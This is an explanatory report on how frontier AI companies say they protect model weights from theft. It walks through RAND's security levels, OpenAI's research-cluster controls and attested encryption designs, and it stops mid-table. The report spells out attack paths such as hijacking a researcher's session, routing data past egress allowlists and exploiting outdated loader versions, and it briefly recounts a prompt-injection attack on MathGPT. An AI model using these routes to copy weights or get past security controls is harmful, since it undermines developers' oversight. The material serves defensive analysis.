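# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they isolate model weights

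## What weight isolation means and how its strength is graded

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, a comparatively short description of how to combine them, and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's filters and monitoring. Weight isolation means separating the files that hold the weights from the rest of a company's network to prevent exfiltration, the security term for copying them out without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published accounts of how they do this or plan to.

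Much of the public vocabulary for weight isolation comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organization RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the files may reveal, and the hardware to run it, which the report estimates would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The report also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

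### The path of a checkpoint

A frontier model is too large for one processor, so a training cluster spreads it over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. The cluster periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to shared storage. If a machine fails, the job loads the latest checkpoint and resumes from there. Data therefore has to move quickly in both directions between the cluster and storage, because the weights alone can take up terabytes and a training checkpoint usually also holds other data needed to resume the run.

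Suppose engineers pick one late checkpoint as a candidate for release. An evaluation team loads it onto other machines and tests it. Some tests give the model tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, so the test machines need a connection to whatever those tools are supposed to reach. Researchers load the same checkpoint to fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data) or to study how it works internally. This use is the hardest to restrict. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, gave the user full access to the weights. Finally, the company copies the finished version to the servers that answer users, often in several data centers. Those servers have to take in text from the internet and send text back. A company may also run the model for its own staff, or let a customer run it on the customer's premises.

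There are often many copies of a model's weights, and nobody is watching some of them. RAND lists the theft of such copies, including leftover training checkpoints and "temporary" copies that a researcher forgot to delete, as a separate route of attack. Its experts scored how feasible each route was against an ordinary technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They gave stealing a less secure copy a 3 for criminal syndicates and insiders and a 5 for state attackers.

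Weights are harder to lock away than a root signing key, which a certificate authority uses to vouch for other keys on the internet. A root key is tiny and seldom needed, so it can stay inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that produces signatures and never releases the key. Weights are terabytes in size, thousands of processors have to read them at full speed to serve users, and they change at every step of training. RAND nevertheless recommended developing an equivalent module for AI, which would accept requests for answers or fine-tuning but could not output the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing implementation. It left open how processors would synchronize weights during training, how a company would copy a model to more modules when demand rose, and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the module's responses. Without such hardware,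 a company has to leave connections open and control what passes over them.

### What separates the weights, and from whom

Network segmentation, the oldest of these controls, divides a network into zones and enforces rules at the borders between them. A weight enclave is a zone that holds weights behind its own access rules and traffic limits, while the rest of the research network stays connected. Segmentation mainly helps against stolen credentials, because an attacker with an ordinary employee's password arrives in a zone that has no route to the weights. The 2013 breach of the retailer Target, one of RAND's examples, shows what can happen when such a route exists. The attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to Target's network to reach the areas that held customer data.

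Segmentation does less against malicious code that is already inside the enclave, and AI companies import a great deal of outside code. In December 2022 an attacker replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. An egress allowlist guards against this kind of supplier compromise by blocking all outbound traffic except to named destinations, so a malicious package may run but can't send data to an attacker's server. An attacker can still smuggle data out through a permitted service if a listed destination accepts uploads from anyone or if the machines can look up arbitrary internet names.

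An egress bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave, whoever is sending it. It is one of the few controls that still works against an insider with valid access. It depends on the weights being so large that they would take a long time to copy out at the capped speed, a calculation central to Anthropic's ASL-3 controls. RAND advises setting the limit with a wide margin, because a thief could compress each weight to four bits, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

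Multi-party approval means that nobody can grant themselves access. When it requires exactly two people, it is called two-party control. It protects against both a stolen account and a lone insider, since neither can approve its own request. An attacker who controls several employees' machines could still propose and approve a change overnight, so RAND's stricter levels delay changes to the code that guards the weights, for example by 24 hours. Emergency access is another weakness. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems often give a few people, in operations or the legal department, "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys.

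A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted code, whether the code comes from an outside supplier or from the model itself. For example, an application called MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn questions into Python code. RAND describes an attacker who typed instructions into MathGPT, and the resulting code gave access to the application's private settings. A sandbox keeps such code away from weights and credentials, as long as the code cannot break out.

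All of these measures assume that the machine can be trusted. Someone with physical access to a server, or an administrator at the cloud provider that owns it, may be able to read its memory directly. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware keeps data encrypted outside the processor and shields it from the machine's operator while it is in use. The processor supplies an attestation, a signed proof of what it is and which software it runs, and the owner of the weights releases the decryption key only if the attestation matches an approved configuration. RAND adds that the approved code must be unable to output anything except the model's response, since otherwise an attacker could request the weights from the protected program. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology for AI processors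 not ready for production, and the versions then available did not protect against physical attacks.

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. This prevents remote theft through stolen passwords and most of what a compromised supplier could do, but people and objects that enter the room remain a risk. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET that found, over a 15-year period, 17 families of malware built to cross air gaps on USB devices. Air-gapped systems can also be connected by accident. One expert told RAND that tests on classified US networks detected unintended communication about 300 times a year.

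### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and grades a system by the strongest attacker it should withstand. Nevo and colleagues first defined five classes of attacker by staff, time and budget, then asked what it would take to stop each one. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also has everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation | Main isolation measures |
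|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access control and logging; encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central stores; interfaces that resist copying; multi-party approval |
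| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Physically separate setup; hardware caps on output; confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Completely isolated network, or special hardware modules that cannot release the weights |

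The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for reading company statements, because SL2's threat model leaves out insiders. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The gap also extends to some outside attackers, since one who has taken over an employee's laptop looks much like an insider.

Three of the measures RAND called urgent in 2024 directly concern isolation: gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people authorized to access them, and hardening the interfaces through which people use them. RAND thought most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year and said frontier companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively.

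Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, researchers cannot make an extra copy of the weights on their own initiative. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make copies at all. Another 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code against them in an environment that limits output, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Everyone else gets narrow functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Certifying them is difficult because a user could extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces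 soften the trade-off between security and access.

At SL4, the cap on output moves into hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, and covers every connection between the protected setup and the outside. RAND suggests a cap of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says the threshold needs more research. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network in a month by any means. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that nobody at the time could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. The necessary measures might take five years to develop. In 2026, RAND followed up with a design for a data center meant to resist state attackers.

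RAND's scale rests on expert judgment. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top of the scale ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Because RAND did not set a test, a company that compares itself to SL3 has not passed one. According to the newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since been working to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt.

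There is no public ranking of companies by security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI after RAND's report came out, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that none of this was publicly stated. Her estimate is an informed guess and may be out of date.

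### Four grades of claim

The companies describe their controls in prose, and the wording of each description places the control in one of four grades. A control is in place if the company says it operates now for the systems in question. It is partly in place if the company says it covers only some systems, models or staff, or is still being rolled out. It is planned if the company says it will build or extend the control but doesn't claim to have done so. It is recommended for a future model if a document lists the control, or a whole security level, as appropriate once models reach some level of capability. A recommendation is a weaker commitment than a plan, and it isn't evidence of how the company's network is protected now.

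The grades reflect what a company has claimed. Even "in place" means only that the company says the control exists, unless someone outside the company has examined it. The claims can also be imprecise, since "we restrict outbound traffic" can be true of a network with three permitted destinations or three thousand.

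## OpenAI's research clusters as described in June 2024

OpenAI described the security of the supercomputers on which it trains its models in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a short post published on June 5, 2024, for other AI labs and security professionals. OpenAI treats unreleased weights as the most important asset because they are its core intellectual property. It also mentions "algorithmic secrets", the methods behind the models.

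Under the heading "Threat Model", OpenAI lists what it wants to protect and adds that researchers need enough access to stay productive. It does not specify which attackers it has in mind or what resources they have. RAND's security levels depend on the attacker, so readers cannot determine a level from the post, and OpenAI does not claim one.

### Identity, workloads and the network

The clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. People signed in through Azure Entra ID, Microsoft's account management system, which can require extra proof of identity when a new session looks risky and can flag unusual logins. OpenAI also ran its own detection tools. Other layers limited what people could do after signing in.

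Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes programs over many machines, starts and stops the researchers' jobs. Each job runs in a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs. Role-based access control ties permissions to roles, so a role might let a researcher start jobs in her own project but not read another team's passwords. Admission policies check each container before it starts and can block one configured with too much privilege or network access. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so one with administrator rights over the machine could read the files and memory of other jobs there, including any weights they had loaded.

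Ordinary containers are also secure only if the kernel, the core of the operating system, has no exploitable flaws. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI adds gVisor, an open-source sandbox that intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Malicious code must break out of gVisor before it can attack the kernel. The extra layer slows down programs that make many such requests, which is a reason not to use it everywhere. OpenAI does not define "higher-risk", so it is unclear which tasks get this protection. In 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs that could execute code in its research clusters.

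Researchers reach the environment through a VPN, an encrypted connection into a private network. An egress allowlist limits outbound traffic to approved destinations. OpenAI keeps the list short by using private links, which connect a cloud service directly to a company's own network and hide the storage from the internet. Each link leads only to the storage account the company has chosen, so the web domain that Azure storage accounts share can stay off the list. If the whole domain were allowed, an intruder could upload files to a storage account of his own. OpenAI uses private links "where offered", so services without them still need an entry.

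Programs also need credentials, because a training job that runs for weeks has to open the storage by itself each time it saves a checkpoint. If its key were in a configuration file, anyone who could read the file could open the storage without approval. OpenAI keeps such credentials in key management services, which release them only to authorized people and jobs. It describes this protection for credentials, not for the weights themselves.

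### AccessManager and the build pipeline

People get permissions through AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built. A user searches for a resource and requests a role that opens it, and AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Policies vary in strictness, and the one for research storage that holds weights requires multi-party approval. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set time unless renewed.

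AccessManager uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to suggest a more specific role for whatever the user searched for. Broad roles tend to spread in large organizations because people who can't find the right narrow role ask for one that is sure to work. A researcher who needs to read one folder may end up able to read and delete everything around it. GPT-4 may suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relies on the requester, and then on approvers if the policy calls for them, to catch the mistake.

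These rules are all software settings, so someone who can change them may be able to reach the weights without anyone's permission. OpenAI writes its infrastructure configuration as code and applies it through automated pipelines that build and test each change. Because the pipelines have access to credentials, only some staff can create or start them or reach the machines that run them. Code needs multi-party approval before it can enter the branch that goes live. The pipelines also enforce the expected configuration with every infrastructure change, usually several times a day.

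An insider who wants to add a file-sharing site to the allowlist needs a colleague to approve the edit if the list is part of this code. If he has enough rights to change the live network by hand, the pipeline should undo his change the next time it runs, perhaps a few hours later. That may be too late, because copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes only about four and a half hours. OpenAI doesn't mention a cap on outbound speed or a waiting period for sensitive changes, both of which RAND recommends at its stricter levels.

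### A researcher's request and a stolen account

A researcher who wants to study an unreleased model needs access to the storage that holds its weights, and an attacker might try to get that access through her account.

A researcher begins by signing in. A stolen password alone would probably not get an attacker past this step, because OpenAI says its identity provider requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof such as a code or a hardware key. That statement comes from a document on security measures for OpenAI's customer services, which does not specifically cover the research clusters. An attacker who controls the researcher's laptop can instead wait until she has signed in and use her open session, which looks normal because it is hers. The attacker then gains every permission she already holds and, if she has a live grant for the weights, can use it immediately. OpenAI's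 *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) discloses a spear-phishing campaign, a set of deceptive messages aimed at the company's employees.

A user who doesn't have access to the storage can search for it in AccessManager, which suggests a role to request. An attacker can run the same search and may learn the storage's name and which role gives access to it, unless AccessManager hides sensitive resources from people outside the project. OpenAI doesn't say whether it does.

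She then submits the request, and more than one person has to approve it, so the attacker can't get through this step with her account alone. He can invent a plausible reason and hope the approvers trust her, or he can take over their accounts too. Or he can wait until she is granted access for a genuine request, then use it. OpenAI doesn't say how many approvers there are, whether they confirm requests through another channel, or how many requests they handle. How well approval works depends on these details. For example, people who approve dozens of routine requests a week tend to stop reading them.

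Once the approvers agree, the researcher can open the storage, and so can the attacker. Private links reduce the storage's exposure to the internet, so he has to work from inside the research environment, through her VPN connection or a job he starts in her name. To get terabytes of data past the allowlist, he needs an approved destination that accepts uploads or a machine exempt from it. He could also try to copy the files to her laptop over the VPN. RAND's scale does not allow weights on laptops at SL2 or above, but OpenAI does not say whether its researchers can download them. It is also unclear whether someone with a grant may copy the weights into other storage with a looser policy.

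When the set period ends, her grant lapses and the attacker loses access. He may have to get past the approvers again, depending on what a renewal requires. Expiry doesn't help if he has already copied the weights. Its main benefit is that fewer accounts are worth stealing at any one time. If, to use invented numbers, 200 researchers each needed the weights for one week per quarter, permanent grants would leave 200 useful accounts and one-week grants would leave about 15 at any moment. The benefit shrinks if the period is long or people renew out of habit, and OpenAI does not say how long the period is.

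The design is therefore strongest against an attacker who has stolen one account with no active access grant. Approval and expiry do little to stop a researcher who gets access for a good reason and then abuses it. The design is weakest in this case because preventing the theft depends on the allowlist and OpenAI's detection tools.

### How firm the wording is

Near the end of the post, OpenAI introduces its protections for weights with the words "These measures may include" and lists multi-party approval, private-linked storage, the egress allowlist and detection. The more natural reading is that all four existed in June 2024, though perhaps not for every store of weights. Strictly, "may include" commits OpenAI to none of them, but OpenAI describes approval and the allowlist earlier in the post without any hedge, and it writes each item on the list in the present tense. McKay dropped the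 hedge in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a news summary from the same week, writing that the measures "include" these controls.

OpenAI said that research needs rapid changes to infrastructure and that it is sometimes "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". Compensating controls are substitute safeguards, such as closer monitoring of a machine that has to reach a site outside the allowlist. Most security teams grant exceptions, and OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting that it does. But a single exception can weaken a rule for the whole network, because any job that can send data to a machine with open internet access can get data out through it. OpenAI did not disclose how many exceptions it had granted, who approved them or whether they expired.

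The post also gives no figures for how many people have access to the weights, how many copies exist or how many destinations are on the allowlist. RAND's SL3 benchmark lets at most 20 people copy the weights, and readers can't tell from the post whether OpenAI meets that limit.

OpenAI deliberately withholds details of its detection tools. This is reasonable, because an attacker who knew what triggered an alarm could avoid it, but it means outsiders have to trust that the tools work. The secrecy about testing is harder to justify. OpenAI reports that "a leading third-party security consultancy" carried out a penetration test of the research environment, an authorized attack meant to find flaws, but does not name the firm or give the test's date, scope or results. Readers cannot tell how long the test lasted, or whether the testers started outside the network or with an employee's account.

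By the four grades of claim, the main controls come out as follows.

| Control | What OpenAI wrote in June 2024 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval | Required for research storage that holds weights | In place |
| Expiring grants | Apply to sensitive resources; no period given | In place |
| Private links | Connect the storage for research weights; used for other services where available | In place for weights |
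| Egress allowlist | Blocks all other outbound traffic by default | In place, subject to exceptions |
| gVisor | Used for some higher-risk tasks | Partly in place |
| Compliance standard for the research environment | OpenAI was "exploring" the options | Under study, short of a plan |

OpenAI's June 2024 post covers its research environment but not the servers that handle public requests, which hold full copies of the released models' weights. It also describes no safeguard against Microsoft, which operates the underlying machines. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had proposed encrypting weights so that only approved processors could use them, but the June post mentions that work only as research on future controls.

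### OpenAI's statements in 2025

In February 2025 the June post was still OpenAI's main account of its research clusters. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's report for the AI summit in Paris, referred readers to the post for the architecture. It added that OpenAI had invested in safeguards against insider threats and ran internal and external penetration tests.

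A month later OpenAI said in a post that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks across its infrastructure, "including corporate, cloud and production environments". The post did not name the research clusters, though "cloud" could cover them because they ran on Azure. It included no findings and did not say whether SpecterOps was the consultancy from 2024. In the same post, OpenAI raised its top reward for outsiders who report security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000.

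In April 2025, OpenAI filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* under a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries had set up for AI developers. According to the report, OpenAI conducts "certain types of testing" in logged and monitored environments that only approved users can enter, particularly when it evaluates models that it has not yet shown widely. The report does not describe the limits on network traffic in those environments.

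OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, the same month. For models with "High" capability, those that significantly increase existing risks of such harm, OpenAI commits to network segmentation, workload isolation, encryption and regular third-party audits, with public summaries of key results. Its wording on access is softer than in the June 2024 post, which made multi-party approval a requirement for weight storage. The framework requires strict access limits and multi-factor authentication, but OpenAI adds only that access "may require additional approvals".

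This difference does not show that OpenAI relaxed its practice, because the framework sets a minimum for High-capability models wherever they run, while the post described one environment at one moment. But the framework is a standing policy, so it is the better document for judging later conduct, and it leaves the extra approvals optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later, undated document written to meet Californian and European law, includes multi-party approval as an example of how the company protects unreleased weights. It also lists encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, which the June post did not mention.

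OpenAI faced a different version of the problem when it offered to help other countries build AI infrastructure, since a data center abroad brings new operators and staff near the models. In a security statement for this program, called OpenAI for Countries, the company promises that no person or organization will gain access to its models or information systems "without our direct approval". It also refers to hardware-backed security and "strong cryptographic safeguards". Under this promise OpenAI decides who gets access, but the statement does not explain what would physically stop a local operator from reading the weights on a machine in the building, so the promise is a plan rather than a control already in place.

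For the rest of 2025, OpenAI used a standard phrase to describe how it protected its weights. In July, the system card *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, listed access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring. OpenAI also said it had additional controls against theft of the "helpful-only" version, a variant of the model without training to refuse dangerous requests, but did not describe them. Losing this variant would be worse than losing the released version, because a thief would not have to remove the refusals. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) repeated the four layers almost word for word, again without figures.

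The clusters may have changed since the 2024 post, which describes an architecture built on Azure. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, is for a manager to lead the team that protects model weights "across multiple cloud environments". Controls that depend on Azure features, such as Entra ID and private links to Azure storage, need equivalents on every other cloud that holds weights. OpenAI's 2025 statements do not describe any such equivalents.

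### The Financial Times report of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, citing several unnamed people close to the company. According to a summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the work began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Distillation does not require the weights, so the controls on the research clusters would not have prevented it.

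SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a newspaper report that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs and a practice called tenting, under which only staff cleared for a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting while developing o1, a 2024 model. One person told the newspaper that at first "you either had everything or nothing", and that access later became more selective. Tenting can coexist with AccessManager, because tenting governs who may know about a project and AccessManager governs who may open a particular resource. Still, the all-or-nothing access sounds coarser than the narrow roles AccessManager was supposed to encourage.

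The secondhand accounts differ on the point most relevant to weight isolation. SiliconANGLE reports both a stricter deny-by-default rule for internet connections and an air gap around portions of the infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes only the deny-by-default rule, which keeps internal systems offline unless they receive explicit approval, to protect weights. This rule is similar to the egress allowlist OpenAI had described a year earlier, perhaps extended to more systems. An air gap would be new and much stronger. It could not have covered the clusters as OpenAI described them in 2024, because they relied on Microsoft's online identity service and a list of permitted internet destinations.

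City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that a spokesperson told the Financial Times the company was "investing heavily" in its security and privacy programs. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to a specific breach, and in that reply it neither confirmed nor disputed the individual measures. Its system card from the same month lists egress controls but does not mention an air gap, so the claim of an air gap comes only from unnamed sources.

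## Proposals to encrypt weights for approved processors only

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on May 3, 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping model weights encrypted until a processor that has proved its identity loads them. This is meant to protect the weights even from people who can open the storage that holds them.

OpenAI presented this type of encryption as one of six security measures, under a heading about "future capabilities", and said they would require research, investment and commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* also presented the measures as proposals. OpenAI said it was "building and investing" toward them but gave no dates, so they are planned at most.

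OpenAI starts from the problem that weights, unlike root keys, are useful only while they are online. An intruder who takes over the machines that use the weights can steal them, because software that can decrypt and load a file can also copy it.

OpenAI's proposal begins with AI processors that can prove their identity and decrypt weights themselves, and with networks that isolate AI systems from the internet and from other customers of the same cloud. For data centers, OpenAI wants fortification, two-person rules and bans on carrying data devices in or out. It also wants to explore remote "kill switches" that cut off a site or wipe its data. The proposal also calls for audit standards specific to AI, the use of AI in cyber defense, and overlapping controls that researchers keep trying to defeat. Only the cyber defense item includes something already in use, as OpenAI says its own models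 analyze security data that would overwhelm human analysts.

### Offline operation and the case against "airgap"

OpenAI accepts that network segmentation is a powerful way to protect sensitive systems such as the controls of critical infrastructure. But it objects that "airgap" is "an underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved in connected systems such as AI services. It prefers flexible isolation, in which an AI system can work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks, while administrators can still manage the machines. The management network would need similar protection. OpenAI says this approach doesn't fit some uses, such as internet-facing tools, but may suit the most sensitive workloads.

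The complaint about the term "air-gapped" is fair, because it can describe a computer in a locked room with no network cable, one with no route to the internet that administrators can reach from their office laptops, or one kept offline by a firewall rule. Someone who steals an administrator's laptop can't use it to reach the computer in the locked room, but may be able to log in to a machine on the management network or delete the firewall rule. This ambiguity also makes it hard to assess the press report of an air gap around parts of OpenAI's infrastructure in 2025.

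But "flexible network isolation" is no more precise. OpenAI doesn't say whether the separation would be physical or enforced by software, who could reconnect the system, or how much data could cross the management network. Writers can fix a vague term by defining it, as RAND did the same month by setting a monthly cap on data leaving an SL5 network.

OpenAI is also right that AI services are inherently connected, at least for the servers that answer users, but the point is weaker for training. A training run on a fixed collection of text needs no internet connection, and neither do many tests of an unreleased model. Isolation is harder for runs in which a model practices using the web, and for everyday research that keeps bringing in new code and data. On a cluster reserved for training on fixed data, OpenAI's offline isolation might differ from a true air gap only in the management network.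 Anthropic has since said that air-gapped networks may become necessary, and OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has added controls that isolate higher-risk and untrusted workloads from the internet.

Encryption tied to the hardware is meant to protect weights from the people who run the data center, which taking a cluster offline does not do. OpenAI wants to prevent cloud engineers and data center technicians from accessing weights without authorization, even if an attacker bribes them or steals their credentials. Access rules enforced by the cloud provider's own software can't guarantee this, because the provider's administrators may be able to change them.

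### How an encrypted weight file reaches a processor

OpenAI wants GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to be able to prove they are authentic and to receive encrypted weights. It also wants each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a company could encrypt weights for a particular group of GPUs and a stolen file would be useless on any others.

OpenAI did not set out a procedure for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains one, as part of a reference design for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, since renamed Irregular. In the common version of the design, with two layers of keys, the release works like this:

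1. The company encrypts the finished weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in a key server. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A machine in the data center starts a small loader program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware records a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the software it has started.
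3. The loader obtains an attestation, signed by the hardware, that contains these fingerprints and a temporary public key. It sends the attestation to the key server along with the encrypted data key.
4. The key server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones its policy allows. If anyone has altered the loader, its fingerprint no longer matches and the key server rejects the request.
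5. If everything matches, the key server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader holds the only matching private key, so nobody else can read the reply. It recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

All of these messages pass through the unprotected part of the machine, where an attacker may be listening. The attacker can block them but can't read the data key. They also can't replace the loader's public key with their own, because the hardware's signature covers it.

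If the policy accepted any genuine chip running the approved loader, whoever owned it, a thief with the encrypted files and a connection to the key server could load the weights on his own machine and attack its hardware for as long as he liked. OpenAI's idea of a separate identity for each GPU would prevent this if the key server accepted only GPUs on the company's list.

The key server is now the most attractive target, so its location matters. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account there can gain decryption rights with a small policy change. A key server on the company's own hardware avoids this problem but requires an external connection and a lot of difficult engineering. The company can also put the key server inside the protected environment so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs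 and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this, although some current protected environments lack the permanent storage that would make it easy. For particularly risky models, the two companies suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

### What the design takes on trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may control every machine, network and storage account outside the protected environment. This would cover a hostile cloud administrator as well as an outside hacker. The model's owner still has to trust the hardware's isolation, the secrecy of the keys that sign attestations, and the approved software.

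Attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved loader has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the key server will still release the key to it. The recommended loader is therefore small, uses as little outside code as possible, and is open to audit by everyone who depends on it. Ideally, several parties can each build it from source and check that the resulting files match, because an attacker who controls the build machine could otherwise insert malicious code after the audit.

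Old versions of the loader are also a danger. If a company fixes a flaw in the loader but forgets to remove the old version's fingerprint from the key server's policy, an attacker can start the old version, get the key from the server and use the flaw to extract the weights. A key server that accepts a loader running in debug mode creates a similar risk, because it releases the key to a program whose memory others can inspect.

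Controls on outbound traffic are still useful when the weights are encrypted, because a thief can store the encrypted copy until he gets the key or someone breaks the encryption.

The need to trust the chip's maker is the hardest to remove. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of a Google system by the security firm NCC Group, explains that the hardware has to see the data it processes, so its designers could always build in a hidden way to extract it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this in theory. It can handle some simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but modern AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation.

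### Anthropic's own version

In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025), Anthropic said it was working on a system based on this design. It described the work as early and said it was too soon to forecast which features would result. The paper doesn't show that Claude's weights had this protection at the time.

Anthropic wants to keep most of its inference server outside the trusted part, because engineers change that software often. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine and looks to the rest of the server like an AI processor. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. An intruder who takes over the main inference server can send requests to the loader, but can't make it run their own code without compromising the build system or getting malicious code past the reviewers.

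This version offers less protection than the paper's threat model requires. Anthropic says the features needed to share encrypted memory between an ordinary processor and an AI processor are not yet well established. For now, it relies on its cloud providers to secure the hardware physically and to secure the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The system would therefore help against an intruder in Anthropic's own servers or an employee who can't get code signed, but much less against a cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor, one of the people OpenAI's proposal was meant to exclude.

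Anthropic may later add an egress bandwidth limit to the servers that hold decrypted weights. The limit would complement the encryption because it would still slow down a thief who had found a flaw in the loader.

### Why training is harder to protect

This approach suits inference because the weights no longer change, one small program can load them, and only the model's responses need to leave the protected environment. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover training, fine-tuning, interpretability research or the connections between AI processors.

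Training splits the work among thousands of processors, and each must verify that the others are protected too. Checkpoints must be encrypted before they leave the protected environment, and a machine that replaces a failed one must pass attestation before the run can resume. Egan said in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a 2025 USENIX Security talk, that clusters of AI processors still needed efficient attestation and key management, secure connections between processors, and protection for the memory on each device.

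Approving the code is also difficult. A company may be able to use the same inference loader for months, but researchers change their training programs constantly. Auditing every change and adding a new fingerprint to the policy would slow research, but if researchers can approve their own programs, one of them can approve a program that writes the weights to an ordinary file.

Researchers also need to look inside the model. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack survey of the technology by elsiejang1, RAND's limit on what protected code may output also covers intermediate values. These are a large part of what interpretability researchers study. A company could run their analyses inside the protected environment and release only limited results, but it would have to decide which results are harmless. If it instead keeps an unprotected copy for research, a thief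 will target that copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly suggest two ways to protect weights during training. A company can harden its ordinary training servers, then encrypt the finished model and destroy the unencrypted weights, but this leaves the weights exposed for the whole training run. Alternatively, it can do all of the training inside a protected environment. They consider the second approach suitable for models that need SL4 or SL5 but do not explain how to design it.

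### Support on AI processors in 2026

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing. The feature shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024. According to elsiejang1's survey and the manufacturers' announcements, support has since improved on NVIDIA's chips but remains patchy on other manufacturers' chips.

| Processor | Confidential computing support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
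| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper generation) | Built into the chip | Not available for large-scale training |
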